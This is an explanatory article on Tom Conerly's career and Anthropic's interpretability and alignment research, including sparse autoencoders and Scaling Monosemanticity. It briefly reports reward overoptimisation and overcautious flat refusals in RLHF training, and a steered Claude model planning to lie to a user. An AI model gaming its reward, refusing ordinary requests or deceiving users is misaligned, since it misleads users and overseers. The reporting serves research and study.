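# Tom Conerly's career and his interpretability work at Anthropic

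## Who Tom Conerly is and what is known of his career before Anthropic

Tom Conerly is an engineer at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. His best-known work is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracted millions of features from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Features are patterns inside a model that often stand for a recognisable concept. Adly Templeton and Conerly are the first two of the paper's 26 authors and are marked as equal contributors. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output.

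Some records list him as Thomas Conerly, so a search for one form of the name can miss work under the other. In July 2024, the computer science bibliography DBLP had eight records under *Tom Conerly*, all from 2022, including two versions of the same paper. It did not list his two main interpretability papers because Anthropic published them on its own site.

No public professional source links Tom Conerly, the Anthropic engineer, to a university or an earlier employer. His page on LLMpeople, a third-party directory, lists Anthropic as his only organisation and shows "Role not listed" for his job title. The page was last reviewed in June 2026.

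Tom Conerly's documented career starts on December 22, 2021, with his name on an Anthropic paper. He had joined the company by then, but it is not known when. His earlier experience can't be inferred from Anthropic's hiring requirements. In an advertisement for engineering work on the interpretability team, Anthropic asks for five to ten or more years of experience building software, but this describes the people the team wants to hire, not Conerly's own background.

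### Reading the author lists

Most of the public evidence about Conerly consists of author lists, which are easy to misread. He is third of 18 authors on *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), probably because of alphabetical order rather than prominence. In the DBLP record, the names after the lead author, Danny Hernandez, run alphabetically by surname from Brown and Conerly to Olsson, then start again at Amodei for a closing group of four. His position on *Constitutional AI*, from the same year, is just as uninformative. He is 41st of 51, and after five leading names, most of that list is alphabetical by first name.

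*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) lists Conerly second of 36 names, after Kadavath. The second half of the list is mostly alphabetical, but the first dozen or so names are not, so his position is a reasonable sign that he did a large share of the work, though it doesn't show which part he did.

The length of an author list also matters, because early Anthropic papers credited much of the company. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) lists 25 authors and marks six of them, not including Conerly, as core contributors to the research, the infrastructure or both. Conerly appears in an alphabetical run of thirteen people from Askell to Ndousse, and the same thirteen, with one addition, appear in the same order on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A place in such a run shows that someone was at Anthropic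 and had some connection with the project, perhaps a slight one.

A paper's contribution statement, which records who did what, is better evidence of a person's role than the order or length of the author list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists Conerly sixth, directly after five core contributors. According to its contribution statement, he worked with Templeton and Trenton Bricken on the engineering that let experiments run on large amounts of text, greatly sped up the tools that collect data for visualisations, and helped with general infrastructure and code quality.

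These statements also have a weakness, because authors write them about themselves and list tasks rather than hours. The 2023 statement includes one remark about effort, that it is hard to convey how much work Bricken and Templeton put into algorithms and settings. The others, including Conerly, probably did much less of that work.

### Features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The small model that Bricken and colleagues studied has a layer of 512 neurons, so the activation vectors there have 512 dimensions.

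Reading such a layer one neuron at a time works badly. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

They look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that represent concepts. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for lay readers, gives friendship, screwdrivers and Paris as examples. A feature's direction can involve many neurons, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

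There seem to be far more concepts than neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for many more at nearly right angles. The overlap between features causes interference. If two directions of length one have an overlap of 0.1 (the cosine of the angle between them), a concept at strength 2 along the first produces a false reading of 0.2 along the second. One such error does little harm, but hundreds at once would hide the signal. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that any given piece of text involves just a few of them.

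Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even models in which only one neuron fires at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this result with a toy example in which a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. This argument depends on the cross-entropy loss that language models use and may not hold for other losses, such as squared error. Because of it, the team decided to leave the model as it was and extract the features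 afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning extracts features by representing data as sums of a few items drawn from a large learned set. Here the data are activations and the items are feature directions. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, this means recovering 4,096 feature strengths from 512 numbers. Infinitely many combinations would fit, so the method assumes sparsity, which narrows the search to combinations with very few nonzero strengths.

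Finding the best sparse combination exactly is still intractable for large problems, so the team used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that can handle very large datasets. Another reason was that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read.

The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation x into feature strengths. Each feature i has its own weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its strength is

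fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. That is how most features can be exactly off at any moment. The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant offset b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The sum x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions so as to make one quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

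‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the number λ. In the 2023 version, every direction has length one. Templeton and colleagues point out that without some rule about length, an SAE could nearly eliminate the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long, with no change to the reconstruction.

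In a two-dimensional example that ignores the offset, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. The single feature (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one, exactly rebuilds it at strength 2, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The first term is zero in both cases, but the strengths add up to 2.8 with two features and 2 with one. Training therefore favours the single feature for any positive λ, because the second term is smaller.

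The SAE gets a lower total loss by slightly understating the feature than by copying it exactly. If λ is 0.2, a single feature at strength 2 has no error and a penalty of 0.4, for a total of 0.4. At strength 1.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a total of 0.39. The SAE therefore learns to understate the feature, a fault known as shrinkage, which Templeton and colleagues believe significantly harms the method. If λ is 4, the total is lowest at strength zero, so the feature drops out altogether. Nobody has a principled way to choose λ. Templeton and colleagues concede that they don't know how to balance error against sparsity, or how they would recognise a good balance.

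A dictionary can also hold all three of these directions, which gives three features in two dimensions, a small example of superposition. The encoder's weights then have to differ from the decoder's directions. If each strength were just the reach of the activation along that feature's own direction, the three strengths would be 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the decoder would add them up to (2.4, 3.2), twice the true activation. For the feature (1, 0), weights of (1, −0.75) work because they give 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 on (1.2, 1.6) and still give 1 on (1, 0). Bricken and colleagues found the same thing in their trained SAEs, where similar features had encoder weights that tilted apart, which reduced the crosstalk between them.

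The description with the smaller penalty is not always the more accurate one. The model may represent two separate concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1) that often occur together in that proportion, and the penalty would still favor one merged feature. Bricken and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when they found hundreds of features for the word "the", including separate ones for "the" in physics and in mathematics. One feature for the word and another for the subject would seem more natural. They acknowledged that the penalty might be the cause, because combining the two means fewer features are active at once.

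But they suspected the model does work this way, at least in part. After "the" in a physics text, the likely next words are nouns from physics. A dedicated feature can predict these more precisely than a general boost for words that follow "the" added to a general boost for physics vocabulary.

An SAE trains only on activations and gets no information about how they affect the model's output. This gives researchers one way to check such questions: they can change a feature's strength, run the rest of the model, and see whether the output shifts as their interpretation of the feature predicts.

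Bricken and colleagues estimated that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 100 features per neuron, on a layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model it was meant to study. They wrote that much of the field's agenda would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem".

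## 2021 to 2022: papers on training and aligning language models

Conerly probably joined Anthropic in 2021, nearer the end of the year than the beginning, judging from two author lists. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues, came out in December 2021 with 22 authors, and Conerly isn't one of them. All 22 are also on the paper that Elhage and colleagues published on December 22, along with Neel Nanda, Liane Lovitt and Conerly. These three may have been recent hires, or they may have been at the company for months and had no part in the earlier paper.

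He co-authored seven papers from 2022. Contribution statements in three of them describe his engineering work, and a fourth is the induction heads paper. Of the other three, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that developers can forecast a large model's overall error much better than its specific abilities. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports on people's attempts to provoke models into harmful output. *Constitutional AI* describes a training method that replaces human judgments about harm with judgments from an AI model.

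Conerly seems to have specialized in sampling during this period. Sampling means generating text from a trained model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws a token using those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Long answers are therefore slow to generate, and experiments that need hundreds of thousands of them are expensive.

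### Training an assistant on human preferences

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn plain language models into assistants. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer, using a second model trained to predict those preferences.

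The preferences came from crowdworkers, who chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each turn they saw two replies. Some workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

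From these comparisons the team trained a preference model, which gives each reply a score r. The difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

In the last stage, the assistant writes a reply to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. The full reward subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the original model:

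reward = r − 0.001 × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved. D was typically below 100, so the penalty rarely reached 0.1, and the team thought it might be unnecessary.

The preference model's score is only a prediction of what people would like, so training can raise it without improving the replies. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one model and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Both models learned from the same crowdworkers, so they may share mistakes that this check wouldn't reveal.

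The team blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good replies. To fix this, they gave crowdworkers the newest assistant, collected new comparisons, and retrained both models about once a week for roughly five weeks. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained partly on these newer comparisons to one trained only on the oldest.

Training for harmlessness caused a different problem. At one stage many of the assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The workers who provoked the models had always picked the more harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but almost nothing about how to handle a harmful request well. The models could easily learn to refuse flatly, and those refusals scored highly. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

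RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language tests but raised the two largest models' scores when the prompt contained no worked examples. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. The researchers' own judgments matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, so human preferences were a rather noisy training target.

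According to the contribution statement, Conerly helped with engineering, "specifically with fast and efficient sampling", and Zac Hatfield-Dodds did similar work. Sampling speed affected the crowdworkers, because some of the replies they saw came from rejection sampling, in which the model typically generates 16 replies and the preference model picks the best. Workers told the team that these models were slower to use, so the team raised their pay. Training also used 369,000 prompts generated by a language model. Jared Kaplan conceived and led the project, Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the reinforcement learning system.

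Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) still used human comparisons to train models for helpfulness but replaced them with AI feedback for harmlessness. The researchers trained models on human harmlessness data only as a baseline.

### Whether a model can judge its own answers

Conerly is listed second on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* because of his large contribution to the sampling system. According to the contribution statement, Tom Brown led the work on efficient sampling, and Conerly "carried out major aspects of the design, implementation and support for the system". Saurav Kadavath and Kaplan designed and ran most of the experiments and drafted the paper.

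The paper is about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely are right. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as long as it could see lettered options and only had to choose a letter. The results depended heavily on the format, and both accuracy and calibration fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

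For open questions, the researchers had the model produce an answer, then asked the same model whether that answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples, it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On short-answer tasks, it worked even better when the prompt also included several of the model's other answers to the same question.

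The team then asked whether a model could predict, before answering a question, how likely it was to be right. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and trained an extra output to estimate it. They drew 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The prediction with the lowest loss on those copies is 20/30, or 67%, so the model learns to predict a probability from yes-or-no labels. Efficient sampling also helped here, since every training question needed 30 answers.

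The researchers trained one version on trivia questions alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version trained on the GSM8K maths word problems. The table shows how often the model gives a higher P(IK) to a question it usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
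|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of the skill carried over from trivia to other tasks, especially arithmetic, but performance on story completion was not far above chance. The probabilities were often very inaccurate on new tasks, usually too low.

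P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had never trained P(IK) on questions with sources attached.

A high P(IK) could just mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On trivia questions that only A got right, P(IK) averaged 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it averaged 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore reflected something specific to each model, but each model's average differed by only about six percentage points between the two sets of questions, so P(IK) may mostly measure general difficulty.

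The results apply mainly to models that have only learned to predict text. The researchers also tested an RLHF model, whose calibration looked very poor at first. A single increase in temperature, which flattens the output probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three different tests, though they expected that heavier training might harm calibration in ways this could not fix.

They had also tried having the model state its confidence in words, as a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains. Later work again asked models to describe their knowledge in words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes an example in which a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but replied that it did not know when the same question came with "Do you know the answer?" After further training, it answered consistently. A few examples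 can't show how common this fault is, but they show that a model can have an answer and still describe its own knowledge wrongly.

### How repeated data damages a model

The third paper, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), combines the two fields in which Conerly has worked. It describes his part in one line, saying that he "made engineering contributions on the scaling team". A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as its size, data or computing power grows. The researchers used one to measure how much repeated text harms the models, then examined the models' internal workings to look for a cause.

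They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small set of repeated text. The 10% share stayed fixed while the size of the set varied. For example, a set 1% as long as the full training data could appear 10 times, or a set 0.01% as long could appear 1,000 times.

The worst damage came in between. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size. Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation based on rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a model half as large has a loss of about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorising the repeated tenth of the data uses up half of the model's capacity. The average loss in training is then

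0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse on all new text. The model can't memorise a large repeated set that appears only a few times, and memorising a tiny one takes little capacity. The explanation fits the peak in the middle, but the team did not measure how much capacity memorisation used.

Repeated data harmed copying far more than general performance. The researchers tested copying with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which a model can predict well just by copying earlier text. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful frequency, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the harm was equivalent to making the model at most 15% smaller.

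One likely mechanism for copying is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information forward from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again, so after "A B … A" it predicts B.

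Hernandez and colleagues scored how reliably heads found these earlier matches. At 3% repeated data, the average damage was equivalent to making the model about a third smaller, again more than the damage to general performance. At one point in the word "unDursleyish", a small two-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct next token a probability of 68%, while one trained on repeated data gave it 0.4%. The team tested whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, but found no clear evidence for either. Bad copying and damaged induction heads appeared together, but the experiment didn't show that one caused the other.

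The researchers extrapolated that repeating data just twice might noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This prediction has held up less well than the rest of the paper. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, whereas developers usually train large models on more, and the researchers expected the real damage to be milder. They also repeated randomly chosen text, while developers tend to repeat text they consider especially good.

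Later researchers have tried to quantify the effect of repeating training data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) describes a law by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeated tokens have diminishing value. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) instead treats repeated text as useful for training but adds a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and it is steeper for larger models and smaller sets of unique text.

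This does not necessarily contradict the 2022 result, in which very heavy repetition did little harm, because the two sets of experiments varied repetition differently. Hernandez and colleagues held the repeated share of training at 10%, so more repeats meant a smaller set that was easier to memorise. The 2026 experiments compared different numbers of repeats for the same amount of unique text. The results do differ on model size. In 2022, a given number of repeats did the most damage to models within a certain range of sizes. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models about half their size, while one with a billion parameters performed like a model 0.8 times its size. In the 2026 experiments, repetition harmed larger models more.

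### Was there a clean move into interpretability?

Conerly was an author on interpretability papers before he was an author on any of these three, so he may not have simply moved from training to interpretability. His known part in the early papers was small, though. The contribution statement in the 2021 paper lists him as one of six people who tested ways of explaining the ideas and gave feedback. The statement in the paper by Olsson and colleagues doesn't name him, but it credits most of Anthropic's technical staff with the systems used to train the models, which may be why he is an author.

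The contribution statement in the repeated-data paper is the best evidence that Conerly was not yet an interpretability researcher. The paper drew on both the interpretability and scaling teams, and the statement credits Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Catherine Olsson with interpretability tools and Conerly with engineering on the scaling team. Two months later, the paper on self-knowledge credited him with much of the sampling system.

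Conerly changed subjects after July 2022. By October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, he was doing engineering for interpretability experiments. *Constitutional AI* lists him in December 2022, but that doesn't show which team he was on by then. His daily work may have changed less than his subject did, since in both fields he built software that let other researchers run models on a large scale.

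## 2023 to May 2024: scaling sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet

Conerly's engineering for *Towards Monosemanticity* involved a lot of data for such a small model. Bricken and colleagues collected 10 billion activation vectors, or about 5 trillion numbers, from a model with one layer. They had found that more training data made features sharper and easier to interpret.

His work on the visualisation tools mattered because people judged features largely by reading the text that activated them. The team published examples of this text for every feature in 90 dictionaries. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active.

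The study did not show whether the method would work on large models. Conerly helped write three notes on related work in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic asks readers to treat the series like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In one note, he and three colleagues describe features from an eight-layer model, the most abstract of which seemed to be in layers four to six. In another, the team reports finding, in models with billions of parameters, features that respond to the same concept in many languages. The third is a toy study of superposition in attention heads.

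### Keeping features alive

A large SAE is wasteful if many of its features are dead, meaning they never activate. A dead feature has no effect on the reconstruction, so training gets no signal about how to improve it, and it stays dead. In 2023 the team used resampling, which reset dead features at four points in training to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even with resampling, more than half the features in a very large SAE could die.

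Adam Jermyn and Templeton proposed an alternative, ghost grads, in January 2024. The method calculates the reconstruction error and trains the dead features alone to predict it. This extra calculation uses an exponential function instead of ReLU, so even a feature that is off gets a signal that can revive it. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation needed but often left no dead features.

Conerly was the sole author of a follow-up in the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He reported a bug that had made the software treat every feature as dead at the start of training. The training loss got worse when the team fixed it. He added that ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and that the team didn't really understand when or why they worked.

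In the March 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Templeton, Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Henighan withdrew several earlier recommendations, including ghost grads. After they fixed bugs and made other changes, those techniques no longer gave a meaningful improvement.

They also changed a setting in Adam, the algorithm that updates the SAE's weights. Adam uses a running average of recent gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the loss, and the β₁ setting controls how much of the old average it keeps at each step. In February the team favoured a β₁ of zero, which reduces the average to the newest gradient, but by April they were using 0.9.

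Not all other groups followed. Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind kept β₁ at zero because it sometimes improved his SAEs and never made them worse, as he explains in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024). The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists both settings. The best choice probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

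### A loophole in the sparsity penalty

Fixing every direction at length one, as in 2023, prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking strengths and lengthening directions to compensate. Without that rule, training could take a feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 1, halve the strength, and double the direction's length. The feature would add the same vector to the reconstruction, but its penalty would drop from 2λ to λ. Ten such halvings would cut the penalty by a factor of more than 1,000.

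In February 2024 the team tried letting feature directions have any length up to one. A useful feature's direction should then grow to full length, because a longer direction lets the feature make the same contribution at a lower strength. Useless features don't get this benefit, so their directions may stay short.

One form of pruning is deleting short features after training. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), for example, includes a length below 0.99 among its criteria for removing a feature. Rajamanoharan saw the lengths split into two groups, but the looser rule made his SAEs neither better nor worse. Anthropic's team dropped its advice on pruning in March.

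In April they removed the limit on length and changed the penalty instead. It now multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, also called the decoder norm:

λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

In the example above, 2 × 1 and 1 × 2 both equal 2, so stretching the direction doesn't lower the penalty. Conerly is first author of the note in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates* that describes this recipe. He and his co-authors believed the new penalty was their most important change since 2023, though they didn't explain why it worked better than keeping the direction's length fixed.

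According to the contribution statement by Templeton and colleagues, Bricken proposed the idea and tested it on a related problem, and Conerly and Templeton then verified that it improved these SAEs.

The April recipe also rescales activations to a standard average size, so that a given λ has the same effect in different models. Without this step, doubling the activations would quadruple the squared error but only double the penalty, halving the penalty's relative weight. During training, λ rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of steps, probably so that features can find useful directions before the penalty makes them inactive.

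With this recipe, the team could train SAEs with several million features. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, so the team stopped using resampling and ghost grads. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), from another group, adopts the rescaling and the new penalty, which made its training more stable.

Conerly and his co-authors acknowledged that they had worked only on lowering the loss, which isn't the same as finding better features. They generally welcomed a change if it consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified training at roughly equal loss. The number of active features was a less stable guide. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many features cut a measure of how many features were active by 30%, while changing the error by less than 1%.

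### The engineering behind *Scaling Monosemanticity*

*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on May 21, 2024, and its contribution statement gives the most detailed account of Conerly's work. The team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. It has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. The team also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

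An experiment like this is a chain of jobs on a computing cluster that run Sonnet on a large amount of text, save the activations, shuffle them, train an SAE and collect examples of what activates each feature. Many jobs need the results of earlier ones, so managing them by hand would be slow and error-prone. Conerly, Templeton and Henighan drew up the initial design for a framework to run the jobs automatically. Henighan built the prototype, and Marcus built the core of the version they used.

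Conerly and Templeton expanded the collection of activations to handle much larger datasets, and Conerly helped Marcus build the system for shuffling the activations. Activations from the same document tend to be related, so without shuffling, each training step would draw too heavily on a few documents. Conerly and Templeton also made data load faster during training, since slow loading leaves expensive chips idle.

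Anthropic discussed these problems in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, and in a video. Strad's *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarises a discussion among the company's researchers. The data had grown to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and shuffling it slowed the experiments so much that the team designed a new method. Strad doesn't name the speakers, so it is unclear whether Conerly was one of them.

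The SAEs also had to run across several chips. Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream, but if it were 5,000 dimensions, an SAE with 34 million features would have roughly 340 billion parameters. Templeton wrote the code for tensor parallelism, which divides an SAE among chips.

Conerly also pushed for the team to train a standard set of SAEs regularly as baselines, and he and Marcus built and ran the system for this. A team looking for improvements as small as 1% needs a reliable standard for comparison, and baselines can also show when a code change has accidentally made training worse. Conerly and Templeton fixed bugs in the training methods and were mainly responsible for handling failed tests. Conerly, Templeton, Bricken and Marcus ran most of the experiments on training methods.

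Conerly worked with Jack Lindsey and Henighan on scaling laws, which reduce the need for costly trial and error. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to its number of features multiplied by its number of training steps, so doubling the features on a fixed compute budget means halving the steps. They tried many combinations of features and steps and looked for the lowest loss at each budget.

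That lowest loss roughly followed a power law: each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same percentage. As the compute budget grew, the best number of features increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the largest SAE and to narrow the range of learning rates, which set the size of each update. In their experience, SAEs with low losses tended to have interpretable features, but they had no proof that a lower loss meant better features.

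Conerly also worked on the tools for studying a trained SAE. With Templeton and Marcus, he made the visualisations work for millions of features, and he sped up the interface that researchers used to change a feature's strength and see the effect on Sonnet.

### What the team found

The team trained three sparse autoencoders. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

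| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The larger SAEs on Sonnet had a higher proportion of dead features than the low rate Conerly and his co-authors had reported in April. The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. In January 2025, Conerly was first author of a note on further training techniques.

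Many of the live features were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including a misspelled variable name in Python and similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to misspellings in English prose.

These features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

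Researchers also changed the strengths of features to test their effect on Sonnet, without altering the part of each activation that the SAE couldn't reconstruct. When they turned up the code-error feature, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no bug. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic later let the public try "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the bridge feature turned up, for 24 hours.

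Feature names can be misleading, however. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the research but objects that most of the bridge feature's activations are on text unrelated to the bridge. It gives a rough estimate, read by eye from a graph, that the strong activations matching the name make up under 10% of the total.

Templeton and colleagues had also found that weak activations were less specific and often came from related landmarks. They argued that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. That argument is reasonable for steering a model, but anyone using a feature for monitoring would have to set a high threshold to avoid constant false positives.

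Features also gave some insight into how Sonnet reached an answer. Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson studied a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Sonnet answered Sacramento, and the features with the largest effect on that answer represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so a search for the strongest activations would probably have missed it. The team admitted that this example was somewhat cherry-picked.

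Lindsey, Alex Tamkin, Monte MacDiarmid and five others, but not Conerly, found the features most relevant to safety, such as ones for deception, bias, sycophancy and biological weapons. When they strengthened a feature for secrecy, Sonnet planned to lie to the user. This doesn't show that Sonnet lies in normal use, since any model trained on human writing will have learned about lying.

Templeton and colleagues also stressed that they had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety. Later evidence on practical value has been mixed at best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests SAEs against random baselines, cites a March 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In that update, the team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

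### Missing features

Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Hoagy Cunningham ran the wider analysis of which concepts had features. For each concept, the team looked at the five most active features and had Sonnet describe what activated them. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

Common concepts were much more likely to have their own features. In tests on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, an SAE with N live features had about an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appeared once in N tokens. For the largest SAE, N was about 12 million. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of having one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

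Dead features don't cover any concepts, so the training problems Conerly worked on are part of the reason for the gaps. The rule suggests that the SAE could have covered concepts almost three times as rare if all 34 million features had stayed alive.

An SAE may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together represent New York City. But someone looking for a single New York City feature to monitor or change wouldn't find one.

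The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, a larger gap than the borough example suggests. They also thought that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They suspected that some features are spread across several layers, which an SAE trained at one point in the model can't fully capture.

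In May 2026, Templeton and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, with an abstract that the original web version lacked. In it, they acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

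## Since mid-2024: training recipes, circuit research and present role

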